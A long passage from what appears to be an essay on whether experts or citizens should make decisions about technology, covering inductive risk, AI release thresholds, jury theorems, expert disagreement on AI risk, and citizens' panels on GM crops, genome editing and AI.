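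The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that values affect the work before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats three doses of dioxin for two years, with about 50 female rats in each group. Regulators relied heavily on this study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the third examination, which the paper industry requested in 1990, seven pathologists could not agree, so they voted and called four votes out of seven a consensus.

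A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which could lead regulators to permit too much dioxin. If she classes them all as malignant, she will raise some false alarms, which could cost companies money needlessly. Normally she could ignore these consequences because she wouldn't know which dose each rat had received. In this case she could tell, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

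The results were also hard to interpret. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean that a small amount of dioxin is safe. But a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1 per cent increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

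In Douglas's view, values help determine how much evidence a scientist should require, but they never count as evidence. Her argument seems correct for research with foreseeable effects on public health or safety, and it means that the facts Christiano's experts give citizens already reflect some decisions about acceptable error. Citizens could make those decisions by choosing a general rule beforehand, for instance that pathologists count doubtful growths as malignant, rather than deciding slide by slide. Scientists could then publish how many cases were doubtful.

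### Whether to release an AI model

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a new AI model. Let *p* be the chance that the release causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. If keeping the model back counts as zero, the expected gain from release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss would be 9 times as large as the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of loss is 10 per cent. If it would be 99 times as large, the limit is 1 per cent. Suppose experts agree that the probability is 3 per cent. Someone who thinks the loss would be 9 times the benefit should favour release, and someone who thinks it would be 99 times should oppose it, even though both accept everything the experts told them.

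The formula also leaves out several things people might care about. It adds up benefits and losses regardless of who gets them, so a gamble with the developer's own money counts the same as a gamble with strangers' lives. It includes only two options, although a developer could also release the model to a few users or test it for longer. And it makes a small chance of an enormous loss acceptable whenever the expected gain is positive, which a cautious person might reject. Changing any of these features requires another value judgement.

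The estimate of 3 per cent also depends partly on value judgements. Suppose testers give the model 100 independent chances to carry out a dangerous task, and it fails every time. A model that succeeded on 3 per cent of attempts would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty, so the test is only moderately good evidence that the true rate is below 3 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 attempts. The right number depends on which success rate would be dangerous and how harmful a delay would be, so they cannot design the test without some view about *L* and *B*.

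Choices about AI therefore differ in how far experts can settle them.

| Choice | What experts can establish | What they cannot settle as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Which method produces the intended behaviour, and at what cost | Whether side effects, such as the use of personal data, are acceptable |
| Evaluation design | Which tests detect a dangerous ability, and how reliably | Which harms to look for, and whether missed dangers or false alarms are worse |
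| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe a harm is | How much risk to accept, for what benefit, and who should bear it |
| Model values | Whether training instils given values, and how these affect behaviour | Which values a model should act on when its users disagree |
| Pace of development | How long safety work takes, and what would speed up or delay progress | How to weigh earlier benefits against less time to prepare |

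Christiano's division of labour works well for most aspects of choosing a training method. It also gives citizens a clear role in choosing a model's values and the pace of development, as long as experts tell them what is feasible. It is least helpful for evaluation design, where value judgements are hidden in technical decisions that few outsiders would think to question. Developers currently make most of these choices. They have the best information about *p*, but also a financial interest in a high estimate of *B*.

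### Do many heads judge better?

Even if a choice involves values, citizens might make it badly because they still have to understand the facts. Some defenders of democracy reply that groups can judge well even if their members do not.

Aristotle thought ordinary citizens could judge technical questions, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives the idea a mathematical form. Suppose three people vote on whether a reactor design is safe, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right (probability 0.216) or if exactly two are (0.432), so the group has a 0.648 chance of being right, slightly better than any one member. But if each person has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the group's chance is 0.352, which is worse than any one member's. With a larger group, the majority is even more likely to be right in the first case and even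 less likely in the second.

| Number of voters | Each right with probability 0.6 | Each right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

On technical questions, a common misconception could easily make people less than 50% likely to be right. Many citizens also get their information from the same sources. If voters all repeat what they heard on one television programme, the majority is right only as often as the programme is, however many people vote. Members of a mini-public hear the same witnesses and then talk to each other, so their votes are far from independent. The Condorcet jury theorem therefore gives little support to citizen panels on technology, unless the organisers choose the witnesses well enough for most members to do better than chance.

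The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on a result by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In their 2004 simulation, problem-solvers search for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20. A solver with the list 12, 4, 13 looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the number is higher, then tries 4 places, then 13, and continues until none of its steps reaches a higher number. The next solver starts from that point. Hong and Page found that ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group than the ten that scored best individually, because the best solvers tended to get stuck in the same places.

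In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) compares political deliberation to the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts start a discussion that ends in a unanimous acquittal. No juror could have confidently reached that verdict alone. She argues that differences in how people think matter more to a deliberating group than its members' average ability, and that the simplest way to get such differences is to include more people. When a group is too large for everyone to deliberate together, she would choose representatives by lot, because elections tend to select people who resemble each other.

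In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacks both Hong and Page's simulation and the theorem they offered to explain it. She illustrates the theorem with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If the die is rolled 50 times, the group almost certainly includes all six solvers. If it is rolled 10,000 times and only the best 50 are kept, the group almost certainly consists of 50 copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that all the solvers together always find the answer, that no single solver always does, and that copies of one solver do no better than one, so it follows trivially that the first group outperforms the second. Real groups of experts are not made up of identical people, so this part of her criticism seems decisive against using the theorem as a proof about people.

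Thompson's criticism of the simulation is more open to dispute. She thinks the randomly chosen group did well because randomness often improves a search, not because the group was diverse. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random group. But that measure compares lists position by position, so it counts 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Three of the ten best solvers in her published run used these steps in different orders. A better measure is how many of the 20 possible step lengths appear in the group. In Thompson's example, the ten best solvers used 10 of them, while the ten random ones used 19. The philosopher Daniel Singer tested groups that were diverse in this sense and found that they outperformed random groups, so diversity appears to explain the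 result.

In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) searched 2,662 publications for studies that repeated or analysed Hong and Page's model. In nearly all the simulations, diverse groups did better when the problem was very unpredictable, meaning that one number on the circle gave no clue to the numbers near it. As problems became more predictable, ability mattered more, and mixed groups often did best. Grim and colleagues (2019) explain part of this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*. In Hong and Page's original version, a solver that does well on one circle of numbers does no better than others on the next, so its "ability" is mostly luck. Real experts can apply what they know to new cases, so the original result is about problems on which there are no experts.

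Landemore and Sakai suggest dividing policy areas by predictability, which they measure by how often newspapers mention uncertainty in connection with each area. They put health care at the democratic end and national security at the expert end. This is a poor measure because it records what journalists write about, and it rates national security as predictable when few people would describe wars that way.

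The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and recognises the best answer on seeing it. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the model's relevance to democracy. He may be right for some tasks, such as finding ways to make an AI system misbehave. A teacher, a nurse and a teenager will try things that engineers would not, and once one of them succeeds, everybody can see it. The model does not apply to estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can recognise the right number when someone proposes it. Nor does it apply to a choice between releasing a system and withholding it. The economist John Weymark showed that Hong and Page's assumptions cannot hold when there are only two options.

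### Authority without the best answer

If these theorems cannot show that citizens judge better than experts, defenders of democracy need another reason for not letting experts decide. David Estlund offers one in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which he calls epistemic proceduralism. Fairness alone cannot give a decision authority, because a coin toss between banning and licensing a technology would be fair but a bad way to decide. Nor can authority depend on each decision being correct, because everybody who thought a law mistaken would then feel free to ignore it. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong because trials tend to reach the right result in a way that people can accept.

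On this view, democratic decisions have authority if the procedure does better than chance and better than any alternative that could be justified to every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts cannot be justified to every reasonable point of view, even if experts know more. Knowledge alone does not entitle anyone to rule. As Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Citizens could reasonably suspect that any group of experts shares undetected biases. For example, AI engineers know far more than voters about how models work, but many own shares in the companies that build the models, and people who choose to build a technology are probably more hopeful about it than most.

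Landemore thinks this concedes too much, since she expects the many to be wiser than the few on most political questions. Estlund's position is easier to defend because it does not rely on that expectation. But it requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, and on an unfamiliar technical question an uninformed vote might not. His theory therefore depends on good expert advice as much as Christiano's does. It allows a parliament to give wide powers to a regulator staffed by specialists, provided that citizens can take those powers back.

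### Who counts as an expert?

The British sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans object to treating "experts" and "the public" as two fixed groups. In "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002), they distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently with people who do it. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

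People can also have contributory expertise without any qualifications. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall within weeks, partly because they had studied a different type of soil, but some restrictions lasted more than 20 years. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had ignored what local farmers knew. For instance, when the scientists fenced in sheep to test a treatment, the farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment.

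Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers deserved a place in the technical discussion because they were experts on hill sheep, not simply because they were members of the public. They would leave the political decision to everyone. By the same reasoning, a nurse who uses a diagnostic AI system every day could testify about how it fails on her ward, even if she knows nothing about how its developers trained it. A campaigner or journalist who has talked to AI researchers for years might know enough to question a developer on other people's behalf.

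Wynne replied that Collins and Evans take for granted which question is being asked. Citizens often dispute the question itself. For example, officials may ask how accurate a hiring system is, while applicants ask why software should judge them at all. Wynne is right that choosing which question to investigate is a political matter, so citizens need a say both before and after the technical discussion. But once everyone has agreed to find out how often the system makes mistakes, a majority vote is the wrong way to determine the answer.

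### Checking experts without matching them

Most people will never acquire even interactional expertise in most subjects. The political theorist Alfred Moore argues in *Critical Elitism* (2017) that they can still hold experts to account, because trusting an expert is a judgement they can reconsider. Citizens may be unable to assess the evidence, but they can often examine how the experts reached agreement and whether dissenters had a real chance to object.

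The dioxin study illustrates what this might involve. Hardly anyone can tell a cancerous rat liver from a healthy one, but anybody can understand that the paper industry requested the third examination, that the pathologists voted, and that a vote of four to three is not a consensus. A resident who pointed this out would have had good grounds for asking for another opinion before the state relaxed its rules, though she would not have shown that the new count was wrong. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly advises laypeople faced with two rival experts to check, among other things, the experts' interests, their past record and how many other experts agree with them.

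These checks on experts can also mislead citizens. Tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating the doubts of a few scientists, so people who looked for dissent would have found plenty. Scrutiny also works best when experts make frequent predictions that come true or fail. A weather forecaster builds up a record in a few months, but someone who predicts an AI catastrophe this century cannot be proved right in time to be useful. Citizens also need to know about disagreements inside AI companies, which they usually learn about only if an employee speaks out.

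### When the experts disagree

Experts have nothing reasonably definite to report about the largest risks from AI, though every division of labour considered so far assumes that they do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, while many others considered it very unlikely.

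The wording of the question affected the answers. Respondents who were asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others were asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI systems, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these figures are rough impressions rather than measurements. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and opinions may have changed since 2023 because AI systems have changed a great deal.

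Averaging does not remove the difficulty. When respondents were asked about the next 100 years, the median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was about 14 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent would go ahead if she used the median and stop if she used the mean. Most people would presumably set a far lower limit for extinction, and both averages would then exceed it.

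More discussion among experts may not help much either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both groups expected very powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how quickly it would change the world and how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires, and no event they could hope to observe within a few years would have closed much of the gap. The sample was small, and the organisers selected the participants because they disagreed, but it is hard to blame the result on ignorance or a refusal to listen.

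Disagreement of this kind weakens the case for leaving the decision to experts, since whoever selects the experts largely determines the answer. But citizens are unlikely to work out whether 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent is nearer the truth when 22 well-informed people could not. They are better placed to decide what should happen in the meantime, for example whether a developer must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, or a regulator must show that it is dangerous before stopping it. While the experts disagree, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, so the choice between these rules matters more than any single estimate of the risk.

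## What happened when citizens deliberated on earlier technologies?

In 1987, Denmark began testing whether citizens can cope with technical questions, which is partly an empirical matter. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, borrowed the consensus conference from American medicine, where panels of specialists met to agree on the best treatments. The Board instead filled the panel with laypeople, who questioned the specialists.

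### The Danish consensus conference

The Board first invited a random sample of 2,000 people, according to Participedia, a database of experiments in public participation. Anyone interested sent a letter explaining who they were and why they wanted to take part. The Board picked 120 to 150 applicants of varied age, gender, occupation, education and region, then narrowed them down to a panel of 14. This process was less random than sortition usually is, because only people willing to write a letter could be chosen.

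The panel spent two weekends studying the technology and deciding what its members wanted to know. According to course material from the Open University, the lay members of a consensus conference also select the experts. The organisers therefore have less control over the evidence than they do in most mini-publics.

The conference itself was open to the public. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, experts with differing opinions usually begin by answering the panel's questions, and everyone then joins an open session in which panellists can press the experts further. The panellists then withdraw with a facilitator to agree on recommendations and write a report, often working into the early hours. *The Danish Consensus Conference* stresses that the panel is not supposed to reach consensus by majority vote or negotiation. This is close to Cohen's ideal of looking for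 reasons that persuade everybody, although Cohen lets people vote if they find none.

The Board then took the report to parliament and the press. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. The panel had a regular route to legislators, though the decision does not prove that it changed anyone's mind, since some of them may already have had doubts. That route depended on political support, and the government dissolved the Board in 2011. Participedia counts more than 20 conferences before then, and a private foundation has carried on the work.

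### GM Nation?

The British government sponsored a much larger exercise, called GM Nation?, in the summer of 2003, while it was deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially. Anybody could attend a meeting, read the booklet or visit the website, and then fill in a feedback form. The organisers realised that this would attract people who already had strong opinions, so they also recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. According to the Open University, these groups were made up of people with little previous knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it, and each met at the beginning of the debate and again at the end.

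People returned 36,557 forms. According to *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, 54 per cent of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in the UK, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. Independent evaluators then commissioned a survey of a representative quota sample of 1,363 people, in which 36 per cent opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The two questions were different, but a larger share of people took the more extreme position on the forms than opposed GM food in the survey, so self-selection probably made the public look much more hostile than it was.

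The survey found that the public was unsure. Ipsos' *GM Food* records that 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, but 56 per cent thought GM crops could benefit developing countries. The organisers' report was also more moderate than the forms. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes its conclusion that the "general population would prefer caution", with more trials, firm regulation and evidence of benefits to society before any crops went ahead.

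The report's best-known finding was that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the subject, which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). This finding means little for the people who filled in forms, because committed opponents have more reason to read about GM crops in the first place. The narrow-but-deep groups are better evidence, since the organisers met the same people twice. Their members started out uncommitted and open to the technology having benefits, and became more opposed as they learned more, according to a press article reprinted in Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*. Still, there were only ten groups, and they did not have the best information. A parliamentary committee, summarised in TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), called the exercise "an opportunity missed".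 The government had released its economic review, scientific review and field trial results too late for people to use, and the committee considered its deadline absurdly tight.

Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided to allow the crops. Just Food reported that Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, said she would not ignore the findings. In March 2004 she approved one type of GM maize with conditions and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. Bayer, the maize's developer, abandoned it within weeks. Beckett's decisions closely matched the results of the field trials, which had found more harm to farmland wildlife from the beet and rape than from the maize. The debate may have made caution politically easier, but it is hard to identify anything the government would have done differently without it.

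### Human enhancement before it exists

By 2003 both sides of the GM dispute had been campaigning for years. American researchers wanted to see what citizens would think of a technology before positions had formed, so in March 2008 they held the National Citizens' Technology Forum on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) report in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* that six universities recruited 74 people through advertisements and paid them $500 each. The participants read a 61-page briefing, which included fictional scenes such as a brain chip that would feed its owner information overnight. They met locally for a weekend, questioned experts and each other in nine two-hour online sessions, and met for a second weekend to write a separate report at each site.

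| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Wanted government to guarantee access if costs were too high | 57% | 63% |
| Thought insurers should pay for most enhancements | 74% | 55% |
| Had no opinion on the balance of risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
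| Average score on six factual questions | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The participants clearly learned something, but it is less clear which way their opinions moved. Before the forum, 82 per cent were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks, yet on another question 55 per cent had no opinion about this. On that second question, the share expecting more benefit than risk rose from 23 to 46 per cent, and the share expecting more risk than benefit rose from 6 to 28 per cent. Participants became either less or more favourable, depending on the question used. Their early answers were probably not firm opinions, which is a problem for any study that measures how far deliberation changes views about an unfamiliar technology.

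All six panels worried about whether regulation would be effective, and five wanted research to put treating disease ahead of enhancement. Their agreement is less impressive than six independent verdicts would be, because the panels had read the same briefing and talked to each other online. The participants were also more liberal than Americans overall, with 41 per cent calling themselves liberal and 14 per cent conservative, compared with 25 and 36 per cent nationally.

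Hamlett and colleagues checked whether people had gone along with their group against their own judgement. Afterwards, 81 per cent said they personally endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, and only 3 per cent objected to many. The organisers took this as strong evidence that social pressure had not distorted the results. The answers are evidence against people having signed a statement they privately rejected, but they would not reveal whether someone gave in to the majority and then came to share its view.

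*The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that the forum had no formal link to any decision, although the organisers presented the results to policymakers in Washington in late 2008. Participants left feeling more competent to discuss such issues and less confident that their opinions could affect politics, and both judgments seem to have been correct.

### Genome editing

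Genome editing lets scientists make precise changes to DNA. If they edit an embryo, its descendants may inherit the change. In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and 24 co-authors, among them the geneticist George Church, called for a global citizens' assembly on the technology. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2020) argues that national rules are not enough because people can get around one country's ban by finding another country with weak regulation. It proposes an assembly of at least 100 people, chosen by stratified random sampling, who would meet for a week or more to consider whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing.

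They offer three arguments for this. First, there is no elected world parliament, so global rules need another source of legitimacy. Second, experts know the science but have no special authority over what the public should value. Third, lay citizens can weigh the arguments as a jury does, whereas campaigners and politicians have usually already taken a side. The first argument seems the weakest, because the lack of an elected body does not make an unelected one legitimate.

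The global assembly does not appear to have met, though two national juries did. The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes expected the assembly to meet in autumn 2021, according to its *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, but in July 2022 Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* (2021) still described the organisers as working to convene it.

| | Australia, June 2021 | United Kingdom, September 2022 |
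|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 23 people, selected to reflect the population and its range of opinions on the subject | 21 people with personal experience of genetic disease |
| Question | When might editing human genomes be acceptable? | Should the government ever consider legalising embryo editing for serious genetic conditions? |
| Answer | To relieve suffering, improve quality of life and reduce child deaths, with regulation and fair access; inheritable changes only later, after more research and public engagement | Yes, by 17 votes to 4, if there is no alternative treatment and public health services provide it |

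The British jury was more willing to consider inheritable changes, but this is weak evidence that the British and Australian publics differ, because the British organisers recruited through patient groups and chose jurors to resemble people who use genetic services (Wellcome Connecting Science, *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing*, 2022). Under Habermas's discourse principle (D), the discussion has to include such people, as well as people who fear that editing will make disability less acceptable. Some jurors in the minority could not support embryo editing while disabled people face so much inequality.

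The organisers also assumed, for the purposes of the jury, that editing would one day work perfectly, with no unintended changes to DNA. This kept the discussion on ethics and away from technical disputes. But it excluded a large part of the moral question about embryo editing, which is how much risk parents and doctors may impose on a child who cannot consent. If experts handle the facts and citizens handle the values, neither group may consider an important question like this one.

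Evidence that either jury affected policy is hard to find. The University of Canberra, which helped to run the Australian jury, says regulators received the jury's report well. *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (Network23, 2024), by a campaigner against human genetic modification, cites a 2023 debate among bioethicists in which Conley and colleagues denied that public engagement on genome editing could legitimately claim to influence policy or advance equity.

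### Does deliberation improve opinions?

These cases are few and differ in almost every respect, so it helps to compare them with research on deliberation about other subjects. *Symbolic-Cognitive Proceduralism* (Richards and Gastil, 2015) summarises studies which found that people who deliberate tend to know more about the issue and the arguments on each side, and often change their attitudes or how they intend to vote. They also tend to become more willing to take part in civic life.

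Deliberation can change participants' opinions substantially. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight Deliberative Polls with random samples of their customers. On average, the share willing to pay somewhat more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The companies began buying more wind power, and in 1999 the state legislature set a minimum amount of renewable generation. This is probably the clearest case of a mini-public influencing a decision about technology, though tax credits and falling costs also helped wind power. The polls had an advantage over the American enhancement forum because the companies had to submit plans to a regulator and wanted to know what their customers would accept.

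The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that discussion can make opinions worse. People who lean one way before a discussion lean further the same way after it, which psychologists call group polarization. Sunstein gives two main reasons. People mostly hear arguments for the side most of them already favour, and they adjust their positions to be well regarded by the group. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this with about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups generally became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

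Those groups were like-minded and had neither a moderator nor balanced briefing papers. Results differ when organisers supply these. In 2022 Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls, and found that polarization was neither routine nor strong. Fishkin designed the method, so he has an interest in the answer, but a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg and colleagues (2019) had a similar result. They put like-minded people in groups and gave some of the groups a facilitator and discussion rules. Opinions became more extreme only in the groups without them.

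The American enhancement forum also fits this pattern. Its participants started out enthusiastic, and their support for government research spending fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on a scale whose midpoint is 6. Polarization would have increased their support. So Sunstein's warning applies strongly to unmoderated discussion among people who agree, as in much online discussion, and only weakly to a well-run mini-public. A briefing can still mislead everyone in a moderated group.

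None of this shows whether people changed their minds for good reasons. To study that, researchers including Jürg Steiner and André Bächtiger developed the Discourse Quality Index, partly from Habermas's theory. Coders read a transcript and score each speech on, for example, whether the speaker gives reasons and connects them to a conclusion, appeals to the common good, and treats opposing arguments with respect. Marlène Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues applied an updated version to EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll held in 2009 with citizens from across the European Union. Some participants met every standard, and people changed their opinions more often in discussions where speakers justified their claims. But even with moderators, working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard. They may have argued less well, or the index may give higher scores to the manner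 of speaking that Sanders and Young thought deliberative democrats had mistaken for reason.

### Must everyone else accept the verdict?

Suppose a mini-public does everything well, and a woman who opposes embryo editing reads that this randomly chosen panel voted for it by a large majority. She did not hear the evidence, and she cannot know whether it would have changed her mind.

Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who did not take part in a mini-public have no duty to accept its verdict. Supporters may say that the panellists are people like them, but panellists are meant to learn things and change their minds, so by the end they differ from other citizens in the respect that matters. If their conclusion matches public opinion, it adds no authority that the public lacked. If it differs, citizens who defer to it follow a view they do not hold, for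 reasons they have not considered. Lafont calls this blind deference and considers it "quintessentially incompatible with the democratic ideal of self-government".

One reply is that citizens defer all the time, to parliaments, courts and doctors. But they can vote out a parliament, and they cannot remove a panel that has already disbanded. A better reply is that people can have good reasons to defer. Dryzek and colleagues cite evidence that people who did not take part can trust fellow citizens who deliberated more readily than they trust politicians. This trust might be well founded, since panellists have no election to win and usually no financial interest. That justifies taking a panel's advice seriously, but it does not give the panel a right to decide.

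Habermas largely agrees with Lafont. In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), he accepts that mini-publics can reach better-informed conclusions and play a pioneering role in politics, but denies that they can replace the decisions of the electorate. Citizens who make their own laws need shared convictions as well as correct answers, and each person's yes or no has to count equally.

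Habermas mainly criticizes Lafont for separating too sharply the task of finding the right policy from that of justifying it to the people who must comply. He thinks this separation works for facts but fails for moral norms, because a norm is valid only if it is equally in everyone's interest, and successful deliberation about it consists in everyone involved becoming convinced of that. On his view, a panel could establish on other people's behalf that an editing technique is accurate, but not that using it is right. This gives Lafont's conclusion a firmer basis, but it seems to count against parliaments too, since a parliament cannot be convinced on other people's behalf either. Habermas answers that citizens need to share a conviction only about the constitution, and that majority decisions made under it bind citizens because they can keep contesting those decisions.

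Marit Böker worries more about the authorities who set up the panel than about deference to it. In *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy*, she argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from those in power, and that a critical attitude cannot be designed into an event that often serves the government's purposes. GM Nation? only partly supports this view. Participants suspected that the debate was camouflage for a decision already taken, but they used a government exercise to say so, and the official report published their suspicion. Böker accepts that mini-publics are sometimes highly critical, but she denies that their design makes them so.

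Most organisers now claim only an advisory role. Dryzek and colleagues say that their global assembly would not legislate, and that its report would be "a first draft of informed global public opinion". The Australian project's report, *Genome editing: formulating an Australian community response*, warns that results like its own "should not be seen as decisive". Claiming only an advisory role avoids Lafont's objection, and she supports using mini-publics to contest existing policies or alert the public to neglected issues. But officials can then ignore the result. In *Less than meets the eye*, Saward (2000) raises this problem against deliberative democrats generally, asking why, if deliberation is so important to legitimacy, they would leave it to bodies that governments have no formal duty to heed. In his view, only a fair vote can make a decision democratic, and deliberation is a useful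 addition.

Connecting a mini-public to a popular vote is one way to answer both Lafont and Saward. In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a stratified random sample of 24 voters spends about a week examining a referendum proposal and writes an analysis that the state prints in its official voters' guide. Other voters can then read the panel's reasons and are free to vote against its advice. One panel considered a 2014 proposal to label genetically modified food. Voters rejected it by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on most abortions, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018.

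It is still uncertain whether mini-publics usually improve the wider debate. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of lasting effects on participants and any effects on non-participants. They judged most of the evidence tentative because there was so little of it. Voters in Oregon and Ireland also had a definite question to answer and a set date for answering it. Most decisions about technology have neither, so people outside the panel have much less reason to read what it wrote.

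## What have public panels on AI decided, and did it matter?

None of the main public panels on AI has led to a popular vote, unlike the panels in Oregon and Ireland. Governments, campaigners and AI companies have convened them since 2023 for different reasons, and the people with the power to act on the results have generally promised only to listen.

### A panel on the fringe of a summit

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, where ministers and company executives discussed the dangers of the most capable models. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, thought the public was missing from the discussion, so it convened the People's Panel on AI, eleven people chosen by lot from across England. They spent the week questioning experts, discussing their own experiences and attending the AI Fringe, a programme of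 events held alongside the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

The panel had no official role in the summit, and no single government could have carried out that recommendation. Its size also limits how well it could represent other people. If organisers draw eleven people at random, a group that makes up a tenth of the population will be missing about three times in ten. Quotas can prevent this for age or sex, but not for opinions that nobody measured.

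### Belgium's sixty citizens

Belgium held a 60-person panel on AI between February and April 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers selected the members at random after sending out 16,000 invitations. A random sample of 60 has about a one in 550 chance of missing a group that makes up a tenth of the population, but people uninterested in AI or politics were presumably less likely to accept.

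The Belgian foreign ministry paid for the panel and hired consultants led by the French firm Missions Publiques to run it. The ministry asked the members how they viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities they saw, and what governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members met for three weekends and agreed on nine key messages. The first, on work, was that AI must assist humans and not replace them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a strength that the members produced a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations.

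Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, take a much less favourable view of it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They report that the organisers gave members no initial briefing on what AI is. Members did receive a list of books, films and television series, which included *Blade Runner 2049* and books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none came from trade unions or groups that campaign on data rights. When one member asked why a session on defence had mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator interrupted and moved on to somebody else.

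The most damaging observation is that the organisers also changed the choice of experts for the last weekend because they worried that the members had become too critical. A panel that turns against a technology after hearing mostly favourable speakers may have good reasons, and organisers who then look for speakers to make it less critical are no longer neutral about the result. The Danish consensus conferences avoided this problem by letting the lay panel help choose the experts.

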